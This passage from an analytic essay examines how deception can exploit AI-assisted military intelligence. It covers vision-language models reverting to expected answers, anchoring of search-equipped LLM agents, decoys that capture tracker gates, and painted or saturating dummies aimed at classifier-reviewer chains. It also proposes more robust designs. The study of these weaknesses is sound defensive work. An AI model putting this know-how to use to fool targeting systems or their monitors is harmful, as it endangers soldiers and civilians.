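The failure extends beyond counting. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *CDH-Bench* that strong models often reverted to the ordinary answer about an object's attributes and its relation to other objects. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of things like a burning ice cube. The best commercial model was right about 60% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

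Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual number of parts 64% to 67% of the time when a part had been removed, but only 22% to 36% of the time when parts had been added. If this holds for military vehicles, a model may overlook what a crude dummy lacks, such as a wheel or a hatch, and describe a complete vehicle. The same tendency would help a model recognize a partly hidden vehicle, such as a tank with its barrel behind a tree. None of these tests used military pictures, so both effects are conjectures.

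### How strong an expectation should be

Expectations can make a model more accurate. Nearly all dogs have four legs, and a model that did not expect this would make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) notes that weakening such expectations may correct a model's answers on unusual pictures but make other answers wrong.

Suppose a program counts the legs in a picture of a dog correctly 95% of the time, and one picture in 1,000 shows a dog with five legs. If the program counts five, the chance that the dog really has five legs is only about 2%, because the picture favours five by 19 to 1 but experience favours four by 999 to 1. "Four" is therefore the sensible answer. If a researcher or an enemy has altered half of the pictures to show five legs, a count of five is right 95% of the time. A deceiver makes the rare case common, so an expectation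 that suits ordinary pictures then leads to errors.

Part of the models' failure could therefore be a reasonable response to the wrong odds. Vo and colleagues found that one small model's image-processing component retained enough information to tell four legs from five with 95% accuracy, but the complete model answered "four" for over 99% of the five-legged animals.

Wrong odds do not seem to be the whole explanation, because warning the models did not always correct most of their errors. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some pictures were altered and that they should count only what they saw. Average accuracy rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Vo and colleagues went further, showing two OpenAI models labelled examples and then telling them that the animal pictured had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. o4-mini gave the usual number 13% of the time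 instead of 97%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8% because it mostly replaced one wrong number with another. Poor counting therefore explains part of its failure.

In some of its written reasoning, o4-mini also questioned whether the labelled examples were correct, even when they were marked as verified. The Army analysts who called contradicting reports enemy deceptions did something similar.

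Training on unusual cases helps mainly with cases of the same kind. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that two small models got none of Vo's altered animals right before training on drawings of animals with different numbers of legs, and 22% to 35% right afterwards. They improved less, and less consistently, on altered objects other than animals.

### The order of reports and the user's hypothesis

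An analyst who asks a language model to search a collection of reports often gives it a guess at the answer along with the question. The order in which independent reports arrive should not affect the conclusion, but people tend to stay too close to their first estimate. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten recent models for similar effects.

The study used 1,000 invented small worlds, each with its own names, facts and 19 to 29 very short documents. In one experiment, the first page of search results contained a document that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer and one that supported neither. Only the order of the documents supporting the right and wrong answers changed between runs. The model could make three calls, enough to search once and open both of those documents. In another experiment, the user suggested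 a wrong answer at the start. The figures for six of the models are in percentage points.

| Model | Extra wrong answers when the wrong document came first | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | Fall in runs whose searches returned opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | None | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | None | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 43.5 | 55.5 |
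| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 21.2 | None |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 0.5 |

The models made the same error for different reasons. Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 runs in which it opened the right document, which was second on the page, but gave it in 43% of the runs in which it didn't open that document. MiniMax gave the wrong answer in 66% of runs even after opening the right document. The wrong suggestion steered the two GPT models' searches away from the opposing evidence, whereas GLM-5 and MiniMax found that evidence about as often as before and still did worse. An instruction to look harder would suit the GPT models better than the other two. Xiao and Yu found that some instructions led models to open more opposing evidence yet answer less accurately, much as training in ACH improved analysts' procedure without improving their answers.

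When Xiao and Yu gave the models all the evidence at the start, they found an order effect in only one of the ten. This suggests giving a model the complete file instead of letting it search, at least when the file is short. But the two conditions differed in more than whether the model searched, so the comparison is only suggestive, and a real archive would be too large to supply whole.

Most models were also less likely to change their line of search when the researchers inserted ten steps of fruitless earlier work into the record. The effect was up to 17 points in eight models and 64 in a ninth. It made no detectable difference whether the record described the work as the model's own or someone else's. The models persisted with a failing search without any sign of the kind of personal motive that a German officer had for defending his double agent.

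Other experiments give conflicting results about which models are most easily anchored. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies in which larger or reasoning models were less affected, and another in which stronger GPT models remained anchored even when told to ignore the suggested number. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) found mostly positive anchoring effects of widely varying size in six open models. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models counted errors after receiving a false, inflated total. The GPT and Claude models repeated the false total exactly in 93% to 100% of their answers, and the Gemini models never did. This did not make the Gemini models more accurate, because they undercounted regardless of the prompt.

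These are all laboratory tasks. Experiments that plant false reports in a realistic intelligence file and measure a model's assessment are hard to find. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found no paper that measured whether people make better decisions with AI-assisted intelligence. Xiao and Yu's documents were about 18 words long and had no source whose reliability the model could weigh, so their percentages cannot be applied to intelligence work. The warning that the question itself may contain the error still applies, since a commander who asks a model to find signs of an attack at A has already suggested an answer.

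### What a tracker assumes

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), researchers at the RAND Corporation, argued in *Military Deception* that armies would still be able to hide from better sensors and software, contrary to what many writers then expected. Data fusion is difficult because a program following many targets with many sensors must decide which reports belong to which object, and it can only do so by assuming something about how objects behave. Any method of fusion is limited by its assumptions, they wrote, and "wrong assumptions will lead to wrong conclusions", however intelligent the machine or the people using it.

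A simple invented tracker shows how this can happen when every measurement is exact. The program is following a rocket launcher, which a drone camera identified earlier, along a road. At the last report the launcher was at kilometre 10 and moving at 1 kilometre a minute. The program assumes that vehicles keep their speed, so it predicts the position one minute later:

predicted position = 10 + 1 × 1 = 11

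The tracking program accepts a new report as the same vehicle if the reported position is no further from the predicted one than three times the prediction's expected error. Here the predicted position is kilometre 11.0 and the expected error is 0.1 kilometres, so the limit is 0.3 kilometres. But the launcher has stopped at kilometre 10.4, just as a decoy truck has pulled out of a side road at 11.1. Radar reports both positions correctly. The program accepts the decoy, which is 0.1 kilometres from the prediction, and rejects the launcher, which is 0.6 kilometres away. If the program gives the prediction and the accepted report equal weight, its new estimate of the launcher's position is kilometre 11.05.

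The track labelled "rocket launcher" now follows the decoy. After a few more reports from kilometre 10.4, the program will probably start a second track there for an unidentified stopped vehicle. The enemy has seen the launcher all along but no longer knows which vehicle it is. Engineers could make the program allow for stopping as well as steady movement, which would keep both possibilities open until the next camera image.

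Geist and Blumenthal also report that some analysts think the usual methods of fusion are unsound, so that even a perfect program with good data could estimate a target's position wrongly. Large-scale fusion needs approximations too, and an opponent might search for cases where these fail. Geist and Blumenthal imagine automatic deception planners, "fog of war machines", that would run this search. The planners would have an advantage, because an army can record its own vehicles as closely as it likes, while the other side has only noisy and possibly false observations of them.

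This advantage is smaller than it appears. A deceiver who knows its own launchers in detail can build a good copy of one, but the trick on the road also required knowing that the tracker assumed steady speed and how large an error it would accept. Without feedback, a planner can't tell whether the track has moved to the decoy. Geist and Blumenthal describe a possibility but do not demonstrate it on a working system. The later exercise in China, in which decoys drew fire from a side with AI-assisted targeting, fits their argument, but it is unclear from the account whether the fusion, the recognition software or the commander was at fault.

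### Does Magruder's principle apply?

Engineers designed the tracker to accept evidence more easily when it fits the expectation, because without such a limit any stray echo could pull the track off the road. A report outside the limit has no effect on the existing track, whereas the biased analyst in the earlier worked example still gave contradicting reports a little weight. The decoy also serves the same purpose as the planted reports of 1944, because it provides a steady supply of expected reports. If nothing had appeared near kilometre 11, the program would soon have dropped the track, and an operator might have connected the vanished launcher with the new vehicle nearby.

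For vision-language models, the experiments support something close to Magruder's principle. The models usually answer correctly when a picture fits what they learned, but often give the usual answer even when the picture contradicts it. These expectations come from training, however, so the deceiver cannot choose them and can only choose objects that suit them.

Language models that read reports are the machines most like an analyst, because they can be given an expectation in words during the task. Xiao and Yu showed that a wrong suggestion can still influence several models when correct evidence is present. But they did not test the principle directly, which would require planting the same false report with and without a matching suggestion and comparing how often the models accepted it. The claim that an enemy could strengthen a model's false hypothesis more easily than he could change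 it is still an analogy with people. It also fails for some models, since the wrong suggestion did not reduce the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 in this experiment.

### The same expectation in every copy

Analysts who share a preconception make similar mistakes, but they usually differ in other ways, while copies of a model share everything they learned in training. Vo and colleagues asked two models each question five times. On average, a model gave its most frequent answer to a question in about 93% of its attempts. The models were right 18% of the time on a single attempt. If each attempt had had an independent 18% chance of being right, at least one of the five would have been right for 63% of the questions, but the actual figure was 27%. Asking a model again, or asking another copy, therefore adds much less than asking a second analyst with a different background.

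Models from different makers offer more variety. In Xiao and Yu's study, a wrong suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 44 points but didn't lower Claude Opus 5's. Variety doesn't guarantee independence, though, because Vo's five original models each gave the usual answer between 74% and 77% of the time.

A deceiver can also buy access to a commercial model and test stories on it, just as he could test dummies on a copy of the enemy's classifier. A military version with different instructions and secret documents may respond differently, so success on the public model would be useful evidence but would not guarantee success on the military one.

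### Military use in 2026

The clearest public example of a system that combines data fusion and AI is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the U.S. Department of Defense. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that, according to Palantir's demonstrations, the system draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, and its vision software marks possible targets. Every American combatant command has it. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official who said that more than 100,000 personnel use it.

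*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the department's AI chief as saying that Maven also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Analysts gain a single picture, but if the old systems made different assumptions, the department has lost a chance to notice disagreements between them.

Language models are part of this work, although the public evidence is thinner. *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari*, a Punto Informatico article based partly on MIT Technology Review, says that the department used Anthropic's Claude inside Maven to analyse satellite and drone data and to help choose targets, including in Iran. It describes the military version as derived from the public one. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported a plan to replace Claude in classified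 work. The department also runs GenAI.mil, a general portal for its staff, where Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Staff can use it for letters and budgets as well as for intelligence, so its existence is little evidence that they use it for analysis.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the agency that analyses satellite images, said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, according to an article reposted by SoylentNews. He was announcing a plan, and he spoke of a "template", which might mean that software fills in a standard form with detections, without a language model making judgements about the enemy.

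According to Punto Informatico, the Pentagon also wants companies to train models on classified surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Such models would contain far more information about enemy equipment than public models do, but they would also learn any errors in the assessments. A model trained on Israeli military intelligence reports from the summer of 1973, for example, would have learned from repeated, confident statements of the Conception by the people best placed to know.

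## When a machine flags and a person judges

Software can pick out possible targets for a person to judge, as it does in the Pentagon's Maven system and may do for Ukrainian drone operators. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in an American corps using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. But those 20 people see mainly what the software selects, so a deceiver can try to fool the software, the people or both.

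### A chain in numbers

Suppose a drone's camera records 1,000 objects: 50 rocket launchers, 50 dummy launchers and 900 pieces of clutter such as wrecks, sheds and rocks. A classifier flags 90% of the launchers, 80% of the dummies and 2% of the clutter. It therefore flags 103 objects: 45 launchers, 40 dummies and 18 pieces of clutter.

A reviewer then looks at each flagged image. A reviewer who judges the image independently of the flag accepts 95% of the launchers, 30% of the dummies and 10% of the clutter. One who starts by assuming the flag is right accepts 98%, 70% and 40%. The table gives averages, so some numbers are fractions.

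| Who judges | Launchers accepted | Dummies accepted | Clutter accepted | Share of accepted objects that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 45 | 40 | 18 | 44% |
| Fresh reviewer alone, looking at all 1,000 | 47.5 | 15 | 90 | 31% |
| Classifier, then fresh reviewer | 42.8 | 12 | 1.8 | 76% |
| Classifier, then swayed reviewer | 44.1 | 28 | 7.2 | 56% |

With the fresh reviewer, the chain is far more reliable than the classifier or the reviewer alone, because the classifier removes nearly all the clutter and the person removes most of the dummies. The swayed reviewer adds much less, finding about one more launcher but also accepting 21 more false objects, and reports 79 launchers to a commander who faces 50. If a single missed launcher could destroy a headquarters, the commander might still prefer the swayed reviewer.

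The calculation assumes that the reviewer's error rates are the same for flagged and unflagged objects. In practice, the reviewer probably makes more errors on flagged clutter, since a shed that the classifier mistakes for a launcher is likely to look more like a launcher than most sheds do.

### What a reviewer cannot restore

Now suppose the crews paint their launchers, and the classifier's detection rate falls from 90% to 50%. The reviewer receives 25 launchers, and even a perfect reviewer could not find the other 25, because the classifier never flagged them. The reviewer would see little sign of a problem. The number of flags falls from 103 to 83, but that could equally mean that some launchers have driven away, and 63% of the objects that the fresh reviewer accepts are still real launchers.

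A launcher has to pass both stages before the commander hears of it. Its chance of doing so is 0.9 × 0.95, or 86%, without the paint and 48% with it. A dummy's chance of passing both is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. Adding a reviewer therefore removes false alarms but can only add to the misses. A deceiver has to defeat both stages to show something false, but only one to hide something.

Operators can recognize Russia's striped trucks despite the paint, but only in images that the software passes on. According to RFE/RL, the Hornet's design could let one operator oversee several drones at once. An operator watching several video feeds would depend even more on the software's flags.

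A missed launcher, even once discovered, may attract less scrutiny than a strike on the wrong object. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action.

### A dummy that fits the story

A flag is much better evidence against clutter than against a dummy. The classifier flags launchers 45 times as often as clutter, but only 1.125 times as often as dummies. If an analyst thinks an object is equally likely to be a launcher or a dummy, a flag raises the chance that it is a launcher from 50% to 53%. An analyst who takes the flag as proof that the launcher is real is mistaken, even though the classifier is working as intended.

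An image classifier's flag may not independently confirm an agent's report, because the enemy may be behind both. Analysts can easily miss this because the classifier does not use agents' reports. Suppose the enemy wants the analyst to expect an attack in the north. It arranges for an agent to report launchers moving there and places its 50 dummy launchers in the northern woods, with better heaters inside so that the classifier flags 90% of them. Because the analyst now expects launchers in those woods, he accepts 70% of the flagged dummies as real.

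The share of dummies that pass both stages rises from 24% to 63%. Better heaters alone would have raised it to 27%, and the story alone to 56%. In this example, a deceiver whose dummies already fool the classifier most of the time gains far more by preparing the analyst than by improving the dummies. The dummies also make the story more credible, since an analyst who has accepted about 30 launchers in the north has more reason to believe the agent's next report.

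A classifier can also expose a false story. If its training covers both landscapes, it flags a launcher in the south, where nobody expects one, as readily as one in the north. But a single flag shouldn't convince a careful analyst. If the analyst puts the chance that a given object in the south is a launcher at 1 in 1,000, a flag raises it only to about 4%. A positive result from a second, independent check that separates launchers from clutter equally well would raise it to 67%.

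The sensible response to a surprising flag is to look again, preferably with a different sensor. An analyst who dismisses every such flag will be right 96 times in 100, but the four mistakes will help the deceiver. Confirmation bias makes analysts even more likely to dismiss these flags.

### The tanks near Arnhem

Before classifiers existed, photographic interpreters did the flagging, and in a famous case from September 1944 a correct sighting made no difference. In Operation Market Garden, Allied airborne troops had orders to seize bridges in the Netherlands and hold them until a ground army arrived. The British 1st Airborne Division was assigned the furthest bridge, at Arnhem, and the Germans effectively destroyed the division there. According to the usual account, Major Brian Urquhart, the head of intelligence at British Airborne Corps, had received low-level photographs of German tanks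 near Arnhem a few days before the operation. His commander, Lieutenant General Frederick Browning, seemed uninterested and questioned whether the tanks were serviceable. Urquhart soon lost his post, officially on medical grounds.

Cornelius Ryan's book *A Bridge Too Far* (1974) and the later film made the story famous, but for decades nobody could find the photographs. Ritchie (2024), in *Arnhem*, analyses one that turned up in a Dutch university's collection in 2014. It was taken from a Spitfire on 12 September, five days before the landings, and shows tanks in a wood a few miles north of Arnhem. Another officer, Anthony Hibbert, recalled Urquhart showing him pictures of tanks under trees at about that time. The plan did not change because of the tanks.

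Other parts of the account are doubtful. Ritchie found no record of a low-level flight matching Urquhart's description, and the squadron's low-level cameras suited fixed objects such as bridges. He thinks Urquhart probably saw enlargements of high-altitude pictures. Urquhart's own versions also differ. He told Ryan that he had received the pictures, but wrote in his memoirs that he had asked for them in order to convince Browning.

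The tanks probably did not belong to the two SS armoured divisions that Allied intelligence had heard were refitting near Arnhem. They included old models with short guns, they lacked the branches that front-line crews used as camouflage, and a training regiment had long used the area. When another aircraft photographed the wood later the same day, the tanks were gone. Ritchie thinks the regiment most likely took them south, where Allied aircraft and American paratroopers drove them off on the first day of the operation. He infers this from the vehicles, a commander's diary and movement orders.

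A perfect tank detector might have reassured the planners, because hardly any German tanks were near Arnhem when the British landed. The Germans won with experienced SS troops who had lost most of their tanks, units they improvised within a day, and armour that arrived later.

The commanders had acted on some warnings. Decoded German messages of 5 and 6 September had mentioned the SS divisions, and Browning passed a warning to senior officers on the 7th. The Allies then enlarged the airborne force from one division to three because they expected stronger opposition. The optimism grew afterwards. On 13 September, 1st Airborne's intelligence summary warned of about 10,000 troops to the north, possibly one or two battered armoured divisions. The next day's summary stated that every German who could carry a weapon must already be at the front, so any fighting troops near Arnhem were probably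 passing through.

Someone could use that reasoning to dismiss almost any sighting. The photograph was only one of several warnings. On 14 September the Dutch resistance reported one of the SS divisions at specific places near Arnhem, and Eisenhower's chief of staff proposed landing a second division there. Field Marshal Montgomery, whose army group had conceived the operation, refused. A better photograph would probably not have changed his mind, because he and his intelligence chief already accepted that the SS divisions might be there but believed they were too weak to matter.

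Photographic coverage also had gaps. Bad weather prevented flights over the Netherlands on 7, 8, 14 and 15 September, and the search for V-2 rocket launchers took up many of the available aircraft. An interpreter or a classifier can flag only what somebody has photographed, so gaps in coverage can cause either to miss things.

### Should a deceiver aim at the machine?

In American doctrine the target of a deception is a person, and sensors are only conduits. *JP 3-13.4*, the U.S. armed forces' joint manual on deception, requires this person to have the authority to make the decision the deceiver wants. NATO's principles, as Ryan and Singer list them, add that the decision maker must be able to detect the false events and act on them, and that the enemy's own sensors must be able to verify those events in time.

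The founder of the decoy company Fog Defence argues in War on the Rocks that the target is now the entire automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, and the speed of its decisions. He would judge a deception by whether the enemy spends more than the deceiver and whether it gives the deceiver's forces more freedom to act. China's military appears to take a similar view. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that the military's "counter-AI warfare" training teaches troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed false data to an opponent's systems, and to swamp them with noise.

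The worked chain partly supports both views. Paint that hides a launcher from the classifier works without changing anyone's beliefs, because the commander never hears of the launcher. It makes sense to aim this kind of deception at the machine. A dummy launcher has to convince a reviewer, and usually a commander, so the traditional rule still applies to dummies and the stories that go with them.

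Even a dummy that convinces nobody takes up a reviewer's time. At 30 seconds an image, the 103 flags take about 52 minutes. If the enemy adds 200 dummies, the classifier produces 160 more flags, and the reviewer needs another 80 minutes to reject them. A launcher that fires and moves within an hour could be gone before anyone looks at its picture. The War on the Rocks article distinguishes this kind of saturation, which produces no particular false decision, from what Russian theorists call reflexive control. In reflexive control, the deceiver supplies information that leads an opponent to reach the desired decision by its own reasoning.

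In some chains, no person reviews what the machine flags. Suppose a commander orders a battery to fire automatically at any object the classifier scores above 0.9. A dummy that scores 0.95 draws fire without anyone judging it, but the commander already made the decision by setting the rule. A deceiver who knows the rule can exploit that decision much as Magruder exploited McClellan's caution, and does not have to influence the commander again.

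Deceiving machines also raises a legal problem. In *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, Corn, a former U.S. Army lawyer, asks who is responsible if a deception makes the enemy's sensors show a force where civilians are, and the enemy attacks them. He thinks the case for blaming the deceiver is clearest when it seizes control of a weapon and directs it at civilians, and much harder to make when it only corrupts the enemy's picture of the battlefield. Treating such corruption as control would arguably also relieve the side that fires of its duty to take precautions. But Corn considers the law here poorly defined, particularly where the deceiver could have foreseen the harm.

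### How far people follow the machine

Automation bias largely determines whether real reviewers resemble the fresh one or the swayed one. It means accepting a machine's output too readily, or failing to look where the machine reported nothing. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Automation bias and aversion to automation have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which three people died after the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification failed. The crews used the automatic settings as established practice. Kahn and colleagues give the 1988 destruction of an Iranian airliner by the American warship *Vincennes* as a case of aversion. They say the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew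 rejected its output under extreme stress.

Horowitz and Kahn tested reliance on advice with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. After answering, they usually received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The task resembles aided target recognition, in which software suggests what an object is and a soldier decides.

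People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. The estimates come from a statistical model that holds other characteristics constant. They count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure reliance more than error. They suggest that a little familiarity with AI can make people more willing to follow it.

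In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated rates of about 8% and 18%.

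The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates their aversion to AI advice. Anyone who kept their first answer after correct advice seems to count as rejecting it, even if they already agreed with it. Each cadet played five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would produce about 524 trials with advice. The cadets' results cover 516, so nearly all of those trials seem to be included.

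The cadets' advantage may come from their training, but the academy also selects its students, and they scored much higher in practice, with 77% correct against 52%. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this but could not isolate the effect of training. The public had also taken the survey three years earlier, when AI tools were less common. A more important limitation, for a deceiver who hides things, is that participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not test whether people notice things the software left unflagged.

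The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than as still in testing (4.6%). Trusting well-tested software more is sensible in general, but it helps a deceiver who has found a new way to fool it. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A deceiver with a dummy design that works may therefore be better off saving it until the enemy trusts the classifier, as the British saved the credibility of their double agents.

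Other experiments compare a person and a program working together with each working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations; 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

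The result of combining people and software depended heavily on which was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people alone recognised 81% of birds and the software 73%, and together they reached 90%. For fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the software 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the software.

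Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for the analysis, with only small checks by people, and few of the studies had measured the AI alone. The result is more credible because it is similar to the earlier one and the two analyses share almost no studies.

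In the worked chain, this suggests that a reviewer adds most when telling launchers from dummies, which the classifier does badly. But a deceiver can change whether the reviewer or the classifier performs better. Software that beats people on ordinary launchers may do much worse than people on striped ones, so average accuracy on ordinary images cannot settle which of them should make the final decision.

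### Flags that people learn to ignore

A good classifier can still produce mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose a quiet sector contains 5 launchers, 5 dummies and 990 pieces of clutter. At the same rates as before, the classifier produces about 28 flags, and only 16% of them are launchers. A reviewer who has rejected five flags out of six for weeks may start to reject them by habit. Horowitz and Kahn cite a 2014 study in which people distrusted a system more after it had failed, even if it was normally very reliable.

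A deceiver can encourage this habit, as the Germans did with British radar operators in 1942. Dummies that the classifier flags but any person can recognise as fake would teach reviewers to distrust flags in a particular wood. If the reviewer then accepts only 70% of real launchers instead of 95%, the classifier and reviewer together report 31.5 of the original 50 instead of 42.8. Paint would have to cut the classifier's detection rate from 90% to 66% to have the same effect. The crude mannequins on Russian supply roads could also teach reviewers to distrust flags, whatever their makers intended, though nobody has reported this happening.

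An army can limit the damage by recording rejected dummies separately from rejected clutter, such as rocks. Flagging either one reveals a weakness in the classifier, but a dummy is also evidence that an enemy put it there. If the system records both as false alarms, reviewers lose trust in a machine that has led them to evidence of a deception.

### Building a chain that is harder to deceive

One common proposal is to have the person judge first and see the machine's answer afterwards. Both aircraft experiments worked this way, which may be one reason people followed wrong advice fairly rarely. But neither included a group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much difference the order makes.

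The method is also harder to apply when the machine selects the images, because the reviewer knows that the classifier flagged every image they see. An army could mix in unflagged images without saying which are which. The reviewer would then have to judge each image by what it shows, but this would mean more work.

Disagreement between the person and the machine can also be a sign of deception. In the worked chain, the fresh reviewer rejects about 46 flagged objects: 28 dummies, 16 pieces of clutter and 2 launchers. An object that the classifier flags and a careful person rejects is therefore more likely than not a dummy, and a second look at all 46 would also recover the launchers. The swayed reviewer rejects only about 24 objects, 12 of them dummies. Automation bias thus lets more dummies through and also leaves the army with less evidence that an enemy is trying to deceive it.

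Comparing judgements on flagged images cannot reveal launchers that the classifier missed, so somebody also has to check a sample of the unflagged ones. Before the crews paint their launchers, 5 of the 897 unflagged objects are launchers, and a random sample of 100 contains about 0.6 launchers on average. After the painting, 25 of 917 are launchers, and the average rises to about 2.7.

The sample recovers few of the missing launchers, but an increase in the number found could show engineers that something has changed, and the pictures could be used for retraining. The increase is easy to overlook because the reviewer also accepts 10% of the clutter. The reviewer would report about 11 launchers in the sample before the painting and 12 or 13 after it, nearly all of them false. An army would need to check those reports with another sensor to see the change. Checking 100 extra images would also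 nearly double the reviewer's work. To save time, reviewers might check only images that scored just below the threshold, but effective paint could push a launcher's score far below it. Searching only where analysts expect launchers would make the sample depend on the beliefs that a deceiver exploits.

People and software could also divide the work. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better than other combinations. This association does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement, and in the 2024 analysis only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance. In a targeting chain, the software might discard clutter and measure dimensions, then let the reviewer choose between "launcher" and "dummy" without suggesting an answer. The reviewer would not see a misleading label, but this would not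 recover launchers that the software had already discarded.

Evidence is mixed on whether explaining the machine's answer helps people. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit in 2024, but in a 2026 exploratory analysis they found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite warns that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and favours designs that make users check the output for themselves.

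Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a 2023 declaration that calls for training against automation bias, among other measures. According to Singer and Graham, Chinese commanders drill their teams to spot when their own machines are wrong. The exercise in which decoy guns misled the Blue side would suit such training, since exercise control could show Blue which targets had been false. But no public results show whether the drills work, and the West Point study offers only indirect support for training. Training also has risks, because a short course might bring soldiers to the moderate level of knowledge at which people in Horowitz and Kahn's survey followed AI most often, and drills could make crews too suspicious of correct flags.

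A team that drills only on false alarms will learn to reject flags, which does not help it find painted launchers that the classifier misses. To practise that, it needs pictures of real launchers that the classifier failed to flag, and an army will have few of those unless somebody has been checking the unflagged images.
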